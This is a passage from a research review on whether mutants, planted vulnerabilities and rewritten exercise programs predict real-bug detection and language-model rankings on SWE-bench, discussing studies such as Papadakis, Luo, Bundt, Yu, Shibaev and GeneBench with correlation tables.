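Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests in a suite. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) argued that suite size accounts for most of the correlation.

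Differences in suite size alone can produce a correlation between mutation score and real-bug detection. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of catching any given mutant and, independently, a 5% chance of catching a real bug. A suite of 10 tests then catches 40% of the mutants on average and has a 40% chance of catching the bug. For a suite of 50 tests, both figures are 92%. Among suites of the same size, mutation score doesn't help predict whether a suite catches the bug. But across an equal mix of 10-test and 50-test suites, the correlation between mutation score and catching the bug is about 0.55.

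The team tested this on 231 Defects4J bugs and 68 bugs from four C programs. For each bug, they pooled all the available tests and drew 10,000 suites of random sizes, then 10,000 more at each of 20 fixed sizes. Most correlations between mutation score and real fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but dropped to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when it was fixed.

Mutants were still useful for building a good test suite. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with other suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring suites were more likely to catch the bug, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 for the C bugs. They were not significantly better at catching 93 of the Java bugs and nine of the C bugs.

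They attributed the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants. For each pair of a mutant and a bug, they rated from 0 to 1 how consistently the same test suites caught both. Half the bugs had at least one mutant rated 0.9 or more, but only about 1% of all mutants were rated above 0.5. Because a mutation score averages over all mutants, the few informative ones have little effect on it.

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) objected to holding test suite size constant at all. Four of the researchers had also worked on the 2014 study. Programmers write tests to check what the program does, not to reach a certain number, and the suite grows as a result. If a programmer adds tests to catch more mutants, and those tests catch a real bug, then the extra size is part of how the mutants helped. An analysis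 that holds size constant leaves that part out. Correlations alone can't show whether size is a rival explanation for the bugs caught or a step in how mutants help catch them.

Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem. A suite either catches a particular bug or misses it, and a yes-or-no outcome can't correlate perfectly with a score that varies continuously. If the scores follow a bell curve and a share p of the suites catch the bug, the highest possible correlation is

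exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. The limit is 0.80 when half the suites catch the bug and 0.58 when 90% do.

Only 23 of the 6,068 available tests expose one bug in the Closure compiler, but a suite containing a tenth of the tests still has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23. The correlation can't exceed 0.56 at that size, and the observed value was 0.31. For 15% of the 231 Java bugs, the limit at the same relative size is below 0.1. Another bug had only one exposing test, and its correlation was higher with size fixed (0.57 to 0.70) than with size varying (0.39). If size were producing the correlation, it should have been lower with size fixed.

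Because of these limits, values of 0.05 to 0.20 can't be read as "weak" on the usual scale, but the limits aren't evidence that the underlying relationship is strong either.

In a more informative experiment that didn't rely on correlations, Chen and colleagues built test suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it ran new code or, in another version, only if it caught a new mutant. Both kinds of suite caught more of the 231 real bugs than random suites of the same size, so suite size alone doesn't explain how many bugs a suite catches. Coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants until the tests had run all the code they could. After that, only mutants still helped in choosing tests.

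They also proposed a graded version of coupling, defined as the fraction of tests catching a mutant that also catch the bug. For the `<=` mutant and the zero-star bug, it is one half. This suits benchmarks better than a yes-or-no measure because it distinguishes partial coupling from none.

### Ranking techniques for ordering tests

Users of a benchmark mostly want to know which of several models is best. Researchers have used mutants to answer the equivalent question about techniques for ordering tests. Large projects have so many tests that programmers want to start with the ones most likely to fail, and there are many competing techniques for choosing the order. Researchers usually compare them by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is higher when bugs are caught earlier. If the tenth of 100 tests is the first to catch a bug, the APFD for that bug is 0.905.

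*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) evaluates eight prioritization techniques on the 357 bugs in Defects4J and on more than 35,000 mutants of the same programs.

| Which tests the technique runs first | APFD on real bugs | APFD on mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Those on different topics, judging by their wording | 0.700 | 0.832 |
| Those whose text differs most from earlier tests | 0.696 | 0.834 |
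| Those whose coverage differs most from earlier tests, among random candidates | 0.657 | 0.800 |
| Those that run the most code | 0.610 | 0.757 |
| Those chosen by a genetic search for good coverage | 0.600 | 0.784 |
| Those that can call the most functions not yet called | 0.597 | 0.818 |
| Those that can call the most functions | 0.594 | 0.743 |
| Those that run the most code not yet run | 0.583 | 0.897 |

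The technique that did best on mutants did worst on real bugs. The mutant and real-bug rankings agree on 16 of the 28 pairs of techniques, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.14.

All eight techniques also scored higher on mutants than on real bugs, by about 20% on average across APFD and a variant that accounts for running time. The researchers then removed mutants that were trivial to catch or that duplicated others. Scores on the remaining mutants were about 3% lower than on real bugs, but tau for APFD was -0.07. As in the invented benchmark P, the mutants were about as hard as real bugs, but the ranking was no better.

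The disagreement is less serious than it looks. The technique in the bottom row accounts for seven of the 12 reversed pairs, and without it tau would be 0.52. The ranking on real bugs is also uncertain, because a significance test found no significant difference in APFD between any of the eight techniques on those bugs. With the variant of APFD that accounts for running time, some techniques did differ significantly on the real bugs, and tau was 0.57.

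Agreement also depended on the program. For bugs that Just and colleagues had classed as coupled to mutants, tau was 0.71 in the Closure compiler and -0.14 in Joda-Time, a library for handling dates. Averaged over the five programs, tau was 0.29 for coupled bugs and zero for bugs that no mutation rule could imitate. To explain the differences, Luo and colleagues examined some of the fixes. In Closure, programmers had often just changed a condition, as mutation rules do. In Commons Lang, a library for text and arrays where agreement was also poor, the fixes tended to be more complicated, such as adding code to handle errors. Luo and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other programs, but it suggests that planted bugs can produce a better ranking when they resemble real ones.

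At around the same time, Paterson and colleagues compared four techniques for ordering tests. Luo and colleagues report that Paterson's group also concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real bugs.

### Planted vulnerabilities

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of partly random inputs and checks for crashes, which can point to security holes. To compare fuzzers, researchers often plant vulnerabilities with LAVA. LAVA runs a program on a sample input to find bytes that hardly affect what the program does. It then adds code that corrupts the program's memory whenever those bytes have a particular value.

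Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, most of them made with LAVA. The experiments took more than 83 years of processor time. The programs also contained at least 50 previously reported real bugs. The fuzzers triggered 3,421 different planted bugs and none of these real ones.

Some of that gap is due to the set-up. Most of the real bugs don't reliably cause a crash unless a memory checker is running, and the researchers ran the programs without one. In tcpdump, a program that analyses network traffic, 17 of the bugs can occur only with command-line options that the experiment didn't use. Improved versions of two of the fuzzers later found three of the four real bugs in `file`, a program that identifies file types, though neither found more than one in a day.

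The researchers' main explanation is the location of the bugs. They defined a program's "main path" as the steps between blocks of code that fuzzers typically discovered within an hour. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were no more than one step from the main path, because LAVA plants bugs along the route that its sample input takes. Bundt and colleagues traced two of the real bugs in `file` and found that an input had to pass through at least two functions off the main path to reach either one. This distance matters because each new stretch of code takes a fuzzer much longer to discover than the last.

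This comparison is biased against planted bugs, though. People had been fuzzing `file` for years and fixing what they found, so the real bugs that remained were the ones fuzzers are bad at finding. A program that had never been fuzzed would probably have had some easy ones.

In its simplest form, LAVA also makes its bugs easier to find by writing the value that triggers each one into the altered program as a constant. A fuzzer can collect the constants in a program and try each of them as input. In day-long runs, a widely used fuzzer called AFL found 655 of 861 bugs with a list of these constants and 15 without it. More complicated triggers helped less than their designers hoped. One of them required the product of two input values, minus a third, to equal a constant. Some fuzzers set the first two values to zero, which left only the third to solve for.

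The fuzzer QSYM found the most planted bugs in 10 of the 16 programs taken from a bug-finding competition. None of the fuzzers found any real bugs, so this experiment can't show whether planted bugs rank fuzzers correctly.

In *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities*, Geng and colleagues (2020) compared 2,669 artificial vulnerabilities from three collections with 80 real ones. They concluded that the artificial vulnerabilities still differed significantly from the real ones.

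Planted bugs can be hard to find. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) tested four fuzzers on 141,278 mutations, placed wherever a mutation rule could apply in seven programs. The best fuzzer caught 8.8% of them, though no tool could catch every one because some mutants behave exactly like the original program. By the researchers' analysis, 71 of 100 recently catalogued vulnerabilities were coupled to a mutation.

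Görz and colleagues point out that collections of real bugs are also biased. If developers used a particular fuzzer while writing a program, they will already have fixed the bugs it is good at finding. Those bugs won't appear in the released version, so the fuzzer looks worse than it is. The same objection applies to the 50 real bugs that the fuzzers missed.

### What carries over to language models

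Coupling rates describe which tests catch a bug, but a language model usually has to repair it, so the rates are weaker evidence about models than they seem. The same test might fail on a flipped operator, which takes a one-character fix, and on a badly designed algorithm, which has to be rewritten. The finding that 73% or 80.7% of bugs are coupled to mutants therefore doesn't show that a mutant benchmark covers that share of real repair work. Coupling rates for bugs written by language models have the same limitation.

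The studies raise the question of how benchmark makers select bugs. Developers' existing tests missed the bugs in Defects4J, and the developers added the test that exposes each one along with the fix. SWE-smith, by contrast, keeps a planted bug only if an existing test catches it, so it collects the kind of mistake that a programmer would normally find within minutes by running the tests. None of these studies measured whether such bugs are easier for a model to repair.

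The main-path result only partly applies to language models. A fuzzer has to find an input that reaches the faulty code, but a language model can read any file, so distance from the main path is a poor guide to how hard a bug is for a model. However, LAVA's bugs were close to the main path because LAVA needed an input that would reach them. A benchmark that requires a failing test similarly can't plant bugs in code that the tests never run.

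General ability is to models roughly what size is to test suites, so the objection to holding size constant also applies to partial correlations that control for general ability. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing their suites with random ones of the same size. The equivalent for a synthetic benchmark is the comparison with release date or a general score.

The limit on correlations with yes-or-no outcomes matters for predicting whether models will resolve one particular issue, but much less for predicting resolve rates, which average over hundreds of issues.

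A test suite stays the same until somebody edits it, so scoring it on mutants can't change its ability to catch real bugs. Fuzzer developers can optimise their tools for a benchmark, and Bundt and colleagues warn that planted bugs with unrealistic features encourage this. Developers can train language models directly on planted bugs, and the studies of test suites don't show how that affects performance on real bugs.

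## Correlating model rankings across benchmarks

Several teams have compared how the same language models rank on repository-level tasks and on a coding benchmark that is cheap to run. Most of these cheap benchmarks don't consist of altered programs, but the results still show how closely rankings on any cheap test might match those on SWE-bench, and how they can match even when the two tests measure different skills.

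### Ten base models and six small tests

The most detailed comparison comes from work on choosing a base model, which is a language model that has learned from a huge body of text and code but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions and work as an agent. That further training, called post-training, is expensive, so developers want to predict, before paying for it, which base model will make the best coding agent. Running the base models on SWE-bench Verified doesn't help. When Yu and colleagues tested six, five resolved no issues. The sixth resolved 20.2%, but its post-trained version ranked only fourth of the six.

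So they looked for something easier that would predict the final ranking. They took ten base models whose post-trained versions were already public, and compared the base models' scores on six small coding tests with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. They give no margins of error, so the intervals here are calculated with Fisher's method, widened slightly for rank correlations.

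| Test | What the model does | r | rho | 95% interval for rho | rho with Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoBench XFirst | Completes a line, given code from other files | 0.690 | 0.830 | 0.40 to 0.96 | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicts what a short function returns | 0.814 | 0.758 | 0.22 to 0.94 | 0.523 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves programming-contest problems | 0.523 | 0.455 | -0.27 to 0.85 | 0.383 |
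| CRUXEval-I | Finds an input that gives a stated output | 0.473 | 0.394 | -0.33 to 0.83 | 0.201 |
| MBPP | Writes a short function from a description | 0.151 | 0.091 | -0.59 to 0.69 | 0.036 |
| HumanEval | Writes a short function from a description | -0.369 | -0.394 | -0.83 to 0.33 | -0.571 |

Only the top two intervals exclude zero. The data separate RepoBench from HumanEval and not much else.

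Both CRUXEval tests require the model to work out what a program does when it runs. Yu and colleagues suggest that CRUXEval-O correlated well because fixing an issue takes the same kind of reasoning. That may be right, but CRUXEval-I requires that reasoning too, and its correlation was only about half as high.

They attribute the failure of MBPP and HumanEval partly to saturation, meaning that nearly all models now score so high that the test can't tell them apart. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates how useful benchmarks still are, also finds both saturated and adds that high scores on them may reflect memorised answers. But saturation can't fully explain the failure. The ten models' MBPP scores ranged from 67.2 to 86.0, while their RepoBench scores spanned only about half that range, from 73.2 to 82.8, yet RepoBench did best of the benchmarks.

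Post-training is another source of scatter, because the finished models came from companies with different training recipes, and a good recipe can lift a mediocre base model. To check this, Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical further training. These models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the same order as their public versions. Three models would match that order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the different recipes didn't change the ranking.

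The correlation of 0.83 can be compared with correlations between benchmarks in the scores that Yu and colleagues list for the finished models. Across these ten models, SWE-bench Verified has a rank correlation of 0.83 with Terminal-Bench and 0.96 with SWE-bench Multilingual, which has the same format but covers nine programming languages. A line-completion test on base models therefore agreed with SWE-bench Verified about as well as Terminal-Bench, another agent benchmark, did on the finished models.

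None of these results is direct evidence about planted bugs. RepoBench is the closest to a synthetic benchmark, since it hides a line of an existing program and models must fill it in. People wrote the MBPP and HumanEval problems from scratch, so their failure as predictors isn't evidence against benchmarks made by altering code.

### Questions cut from real agent runs

Yu and colleagues' own predictors start the base model in the middle of a job that another model has nearly finished. They recorded leading models solving programming tasks, then replayed each successful run and ran the tests at different points to find the first edit after which they all passed. In the shop example, an agent might read the complaint, search for the rating function, run the tests, and finally change `<=` back to `<`. That last edit is the decisive step. The base model receives everything that came before it,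 and the researchers measure one of three things:

- how probable the base model finds the recorded edit, in bits per byte (the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, divided by its length in bytes, so that lower is better);
- how often the base model picks the recorded edit from four candidates, the other three of which fail the tests;
- how often the base model can finish the job itself within three steps, given 32 attempts.

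The runs behind the following results came from DeepSWE, a collection of original programming tasks separate from SWE-bench.

| Measure | rho with SWE-bench Verified | 95% interval | rho with SWE-bench Multilingual | rho with Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the recorded edit | 0.964 | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.976 | 0.833 |
| Finishing the job | 0.951 | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.945 | 0.930 |
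| Choosing from four edits | 0.867 | 0.51 to 0.97 | 0.927 | 0.796 |

All three beat the best of the small tests, though the intervals overlap with RepoBench's. The multiple-choice questions ranked the models well and HumanEval ranked them badly, even though writing a function looks much more like programming than picking an answer does. All three successful measures require the model to make sense of a long record of searches, source code and test output, as it would when resolving an issue. If this explains their success, benchmark makers would do better to preserve the context of a real task than to worry about the form of the question.

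However, nobody has tested this by asking the same questions without the context. The question format clearly matters too. When Yu and colleagues kept the context and the four candidate edits but scored each edit separately, the correlation was 0.665. Showing all four together raised it to 0.806, and letting the model reason first raised it to 0.867. Multiple-choice questions made from SWE-bench Pro tasks reached only 0.61. The probability measure was steadier, at 0.92 to 0.96 whichever tasks the runs came from. Across all the variants, correlations on the same ten models ranged from 0.58 to 0.99, and reporting the best of many variants on ten models tends to overstate the correlation.

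The probability measure may also reflect exposure to agent transcripts rather than coding skill. A base model trained on many such transcripts will easily predict the next line of another. Yu and colleagues suspect something similar of the one base model that resolved issues unaided. A model trained this way may well become a good agent, in which case the measure's prediction would still be correct.

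The method needs only a successful run and a test suite, so it would also work on planted bugs, though Yu and colleagues didn't try that.

### A test that works with broken questions

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) had already built *APTBench*, a test for base models made from agents' work. It has 3,727 questions on software and 2,255 on research using the web. Sources for the software questions include installation instructions for research code, recorded agent runs released with SWE-smith, and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench issues. In one type, the model reads an issue and picks out the faulty piece of code. In another, it reads the first part of an agent's run and writes the next command.

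Qin and colleagues found that general tests poorly predicted how models would score on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. Six models with nearly equal scores on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. EvalPlus, a stricter version of HumanEval and MBPP, also correlated weakly with those scores, while both halves of APTBench correlated much more strongly.

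Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on their ten models. The software half had a rank correlation of 0.879 with SWE-bench Verified (interval 0.54 to 0.97), and the web-research half had one of 0.903 (0.62 to 0.98). So the questions with no programming in them did at least as well as the questions about programming. The best of the 19 component tests, at 0.988, asked for short answers to research questions in Chinese and marked them by the words they shared with the right answer. Picking out the faulty code reached only 0.377, and writing the next command 0.232. (The marking may be partly to blame for the last one, because a command had to match exactly. In Qin and colleagues' results, GLM-4.5 got none right while its smaller sibling got 27%.)

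These results don't fit well with the idea that a coding test predicts well because it resembles coding. They don't fit well with the context explanation either, because Qin and colleagues found that the correlation rose when they removed the component tests with the longest contexts.

Yu and colleagues then checked 1,682 of the software questions, using an automated review with a written rubric, and judged 727 (43.2%) invalid because the official answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. One question listed "I need to run the script again" as both option A and option C, but the official answer was only A. Another asked how somebody had processed a dataset, and the official answer was to reinstall a software package. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival test, but readers can see the flaws in examples like these for themselves.

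The worst component covered errors during installation. Of its 147 questions, 133 were judged invalid, but its correlation with SWE-bench Verified was still 0.770.

A broken test can still rank models correctly. Qin and colleagues made the wrong options by deleting, adding or shuffling steps in the official answer, so a capable model can spot the one orderly plan whether or not it answers the question. If this is what happened, the component measured a real ability that had little to do with fixing installation errors. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the questions are valid.

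### Shared ability and shared format

Desai and colleagues looked for the same problem across a much wider range of tests. They started with 56 benchmarks, then dropped four that barely separated the models and four whose results depended on how a model formatted its answers. They grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each was meant to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias. The model rankings often did not distinguish one capability from another.

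They also checked individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gives every language model a single ability score, and another that gives it a separate score for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two predicted held-out answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate scores improved the prediction by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. Reasoning benchmarks therefore differed from knowledge benchmarks no more than they differed from each other.

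A shared format added more to the correlation between two benchmarks than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues estimated both effects for the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. The formats were multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by another language model. When they distinguished only between benchmarks marked by a language model and all others, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and slightly negative for subject.

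These figures don't apply directly to coding agents, since every benchmark in the study consisted of single questions and answers. The researchers also didn't remove general ability from the correlations, although they suggest doing so by finding the main pattern common to all the benchmarks and subtracting it from each.

APTBench's results suggest that a synthetic benchmark should predict performance on real software tasks better than a non-programming test run on the same models, as well as better than release date and a general score. APTBench's software questions don't meet this standard, because they predicted no better than its web-research questions.

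HumanEval, MBPP and MMLU did not correlate highly with SWE-bench, even though they test programming skill or general knowledge. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, however, found that SWE-bench Verified correlated closely with two mathematics contests. Whether an unrelated test correlates with SWE-bench depends on which models are in the sample and whether the test is still hard for them, so the correlation has to be measured each time.

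### Damaged methods in Django

Four searches of the preprint literature found no code-transformation benchmark whose developers have published a correlation with repository-level scores that is adjusted for general ability. Breakpoint (Hariharan et al.), a typical case, examines how a function's length and position in the program affect the difficulty of repairing it, but doesn't compare its scores with SWE-bench scores.

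One study contains the scores needed for an unadjusted correlation. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, made three kinds of task from 359 methods (functions that belong to a class) in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. In the first, the model rewrites a deleted method from its description. In the second, it finishes a method whose second half is missing. In the third, it uses the error output from the tests to find and repair a damaged method in a file. For 298 of the repair tasks, the damage was a language model's own failed attempt to write the method. For the other 61, the researchers shuffled the method's symbols.

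Django supplies 46% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, so if performance on any altered code predicts SWE-bench scores, performance on altered Django code should. The following correlations use the SWE-bench Verified scores that Shibaev and colleagues list for ten models.

| Test | rho with SWE-bench Verified | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a deleted method | 0.77 | 0.25 to 0.94 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.43 | -0.29 to 0.84 |
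| Repairing a damaged method | 0.31 | -0.42 to 0.79 |
| Finishing half a method | 0.07 | -0.60 to 0.68 |

Repairing planted bugs in Django was no better a guide than solving contest puzzles. Deletion did better, and its interval excludes zero.

Three of the ten models are general models, though, and the other seven are general models that various teams trained further on issue-resolving runs to do well on SWE-bench. One general model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, resolved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified and repaired 47.4% of the damaged methods. The four models trained further from it resolved 34.4% to 40.2% of the issues but repaired only 13.9% to 41.8% of the methods. The extra training raised SWE-bench scores without raising repair scores, which disrupts a correlation that might have held among models trained alike. Among the seven specially trained models, the correlation for the repair tasks reaches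 0.75, but largely because the two smallest models rank near the bottom on both benchmarks.

Shibaev and colleagues ran these tasks without an agent. The model saw one prompt and gave one answer, whereas SWE-bench scores come from models working in agents. For four of the models, they also ran the deletion tasks inside SWE-agent, with a limit of ten steps. (In the table, 7B and 32B give the models' sizes in billions of adjustable numbers.)

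| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Deleted methods, no agent | Deleted methods, in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.8% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 15.2% | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2% | 66.6% | 39.6% |

The four models' ranking has a correlation of 0.4 with their SWE-bench ranking without the agent, and matches it exactly with the agent. The deleted methods are the same in both cases, so the change comes entirely from the set-up. With only four models, two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 24. The step limit also exaggerates the gaps between models. With 75 steps, the larger SWE-agent-LM's score rose from 39.6% to 63.5%. Still, this is the clearest available sign that a synthetic benchmark can match SWE-bench's ranking by testing whether models can operate an agent.

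That is useful to a company that will run the model in the same agent, but the correlation would be evidence of a shared coding skill only if it also held in a different set-up.

Model rankings also depend on how the code is altered. Shibaev and colleagues tested eight commercial models from 2025 on all three kinds of Django task, again without an agent. The models' scores give rank correlations of 0.55 between rewriting deleted methods and finishing half-deleted ones, 0.26 between rewriting and repairing, and 0.17 between finishing and repairing. If two tests have a correlation of c with each other, they can't both have a correlation above √((1 + c)/2) with any third ranking of the same models. For rewriting and repairing, that limit is 0.79, so at least one of them must have a correlation below 0.8 with SWE-bench on these models, even though both use the same methods from the same project.

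A realistic task can have a low correlation with SWE-bench. *EDIT-Bench* (2025) uses real requests that programmers made to an AI assistant while editing code, and its correlation with SWE-bench across 17 models was only 0.32, with an interval of about -0.19 to 0.69. *XREPOTEST* (2026) asks models to write tests for code in real repositories. Across 12 models, the rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified was 0.13 for the code success rate and clearly higher for the share of tests that pass. Editing code and writing tests are both ordinary parts of a programmer's job, but SWE-bench measures how well models resolve issues. A synthetic benchmark that ranks models differently may be measuring another part of the job.

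## Comparing average scores on synthetic and real benchmarks

Some researchers compare average scores instead of rankings. The main example is GeneBench, the benchmark of heavily rewritten exercise programs. Chen and colleagues argue that it can stand in for a real benchmark because models repair its bugs about as often as they fix real issues. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who studied test suites.)

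### Making short programs more complicated

Exercise programs are much simpler than the code that professionals maintain. To measure the gap, the GeneBench researchers chose seven signs of complexity:

- the number of independent paths through the code
- conditions made of several parts
- nested loops and conditions
- difficult constructs such as threads, recursion and decorators (wrappers around a function)
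- calls to outside libraries
- dependencies between classes
- dependencies within a class

They averaged each measure over the faulty classes in SWE-bench. A program's relative complexity is then

(1/7) × Σ min(Cᵢ / Tᵢ, 1)

where Cᵢ is the program's value on measure i and Tᵢ is the SWE-bench average. A program scores 1 only if it reaches the average on all seven measures. The programs in HumanEval scored 0.04.

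GeneBench has 22 operators for raising this score without changing what the program does. Twelve of them change its structure, for example by moving a calculation into another file or turning a loop into recursion. Eight add library calls, and two rename things. A genetic search, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps the best variants, decides which operators to use and where:

1. It scores every variant of a program for complexity and for readability, using 13 readability measures such as length and depth of nesting.
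2. It finds the variants that no other variant beats on both counts, and selects the most complex of these for further changes.
3. It applies each suitable operator at a random place where that operator hasn't been used, and a language model replaces artificial names with natural ones.
4. It discards a new variant that fails the original tests, that a style checker rates below the original program, or that is no more readable than the SWE-bench average on any one measure.
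5. It repeats this for up to an hour, then keeps the most complex of the unbeaten variants.

The researchers ran the search on 714 Python programs: 164 from HumanEval, 200 from CRUXEval, 250 from Avatar (a set of programs for translation into Java) and all 100 classes in ClassEval, a hand-written set. Each program went through an average of 10.7 operators.

Rewriting raised the average relative complexity from 0.08 to 0.21, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is still far from real code. (SWE-bench's own classes would average less than 1, because the formula gives no credit for exceeding the average. The gap is therefore somewhat smaller than it looks.)

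Some of the added complexity also does no work. In the researchers' own example, the original function removes some text and capitalises a letter. The rewritten version does part of this in a separate thread and then waits for the thread to finish. It also runs a statistical test on six fixed numbers and throws away the result. The shop's rating function would look like this after similar treatment:

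```python
import queue, threading
from scipy.stats import ttest_ind

def average_rating(ratings, minimum=3):
    """Mean of the ratings, or None if there are fewer than `minimum`."""
    if len(ratings) < minimum:
        return None
    results = queue.Queue()
    worker = threading.Thread(target=lambda: results.put(sum(ratings)))
    worker.start()
    worker.join()
    ttest_ind([31, 91, 49], [39, 26, 7])
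    return results.get() / len(ratings)
```

The thread is pointless, but a reader has to follow the total through it to know what the function returns. The call to `ttest_ind` raises the count of library calls, but a reader can ignore it. In real code, the program usually needs the result of a library call, so anyone repairing the program may have to know what the library does.

Ignoring irrelevant code is a useful skill too, since real projects contain a lot of code unrelated to any given bug. But a model that is good at ignoring code isn't necessarily good at understanding it, and the complexity score doesn't separate the two skills.

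### What the 35% drop measures

Chen and colleagues gave 13 models four kinds of task before and after rewriting, with bug repair tested on two sets of programs.

| Task | Source of programs | Average score before | Average score after | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an input that gives a stated output | CRUXEval | 56.7% | 49.6% | 14.9% |
| Predict a function's output | CRUXEval | 57.2% | 46.2% | 23.6% |
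| Translate Python into Java | Avatar | 43.5% | 21.7% | 60.5% |
| Repair a function | HumanEval | 66.4% | 45.3% | 35.8% |
| Repair a class | ClassEval | 32.1% | 20.6% | 41.5% |

The headline average drop of 35.2% is the mean of the last column, so it gives a lot of weight to models that could already hardly do the task. One model went from translating 4.8% of the programs to 0.8%, which counts as a drop of 83%. The average score across the five rows fell from 51.2% to 36.7%, a relative drop of 28%.

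Ten of the 13 are open models from 2023 and 2024, with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters. The other three are GPT-4o, from 2024, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, from 2025. All are several generations old, yet DeepSeek-R1 lost only 7.3% on average, and o4-mini still predicted 96% of outputs correctly after the code was rewritten. We would therefore probably learn little about this year's models from that part of GeneBench.

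The researchers interpret the drop as difficulty with real-world complexity, and their evidence does connect it to complexity of some kind. Among programs a model had solved before rewriting, those it then failed were significantly more complex than those it still solved. When the researchers applied only one operator to each program, the results hardly changed, so one stray statistical test wasn't enough to cause the drop. Length doesn't explain the pattern well either. Rewriting made the CRUXEval programs six times as long, yet scores fell least on one of the tasks that used them.

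None of this shows that the added complexity resembles the complexity of real projects. A direct check would be to rewrite one set of programs by adding only calls whose results go unused, and another by making only changes that affect the calculation, then compare the scores. Chen and colleagues didn't run that experiment.

The researchers also tested whether models could learn to cope with the rewriting. Showing a model an example of rewritten code didn't help overall, and scores still dropped by 41.0% on average. Training two models on 106,000 rewritten programs reduced their drops from 48% and 36% to an average of 17%. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with the style of rewriting. But the training set included other variants of the test programs, so the models may instead have learned the programs themselves. The researchers didn't check whether the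 trained models became better at fixing real issues.

### Repairing mutants and repairing issues

Chen and colleagues argue that GeneBench can stand in for real benchmarks. They compared it with a real benchmark only for repair, using the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, because they found none for predicting inputs and outputs and couldn't get a translation benchmark to work.

The researchers kept the 94 issues whose human fix added at most three more lines than it deleted, so that the real bugs would be about as small as the planted ones. The planted bugs were mutants with up to three changes, such as swapped operators and reversed true-or-false values. They planted the same bug in the original and rewritten versions of each program.

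| Model | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, rewritten | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, rewritten | Real issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95.7% | 73.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 89.0% | 48.0% | 45.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.8% | 38.0% | 21.0% | 47.9% |
| CodeLlama-34B, instruct | 58.5% | 50.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% | 17.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B, instruct | 51.2% | 35.4% | 23.0% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
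| CodeLlama-13B, base | 25.0% | 8.5% | 9.0% | 4.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B, instruct | 79.9% | 50.6% | 51.0% | 38.0% | 10.6% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 63.4% | 21.3% | 31.0% | 21.0% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, instruct | 70.1% | 48.8% | 42.0% | 29.0% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, base | 59.1% | 36.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% | 4.3% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 46.3% | 16.5% | 19.0% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| SemCoder | 78.7% | 50.0% | 32.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
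| WizardCoder-15B | 59.1% | 32.3% | 31.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 66.4% | 45.3% | 32.1% | 20.6% | 17.6% |

Chen and colleagues point out that the averages on rewritten programs (45.3% and 20.6%) are much closer to the 17.6% on real issues than the averages on the original programs are.

The comparison has several strengths. The researchers tested the same 13 models on the synthetic and real benchmarks, measured the complexity of both kinds of code, and matched the bugs roughly by size. They also told the models which file contained each real bug, so the models didn't have to search a whole project on the real benchmark when the synthetic one required no such search.

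The model also received different information for the two kinds of task. For a planted bug, it got a description of what the code should do, the buggy program, and both passing and failing tests. For a real issue, it got the user's report and the code of the faulty classes. The model worked on real issues through Agentless, a fixed sequence of steps for locating a fault and writing a repair, and on GeneBench tasks from a single prompt. Changing either set-up could have moved the averages closer together or further apart.

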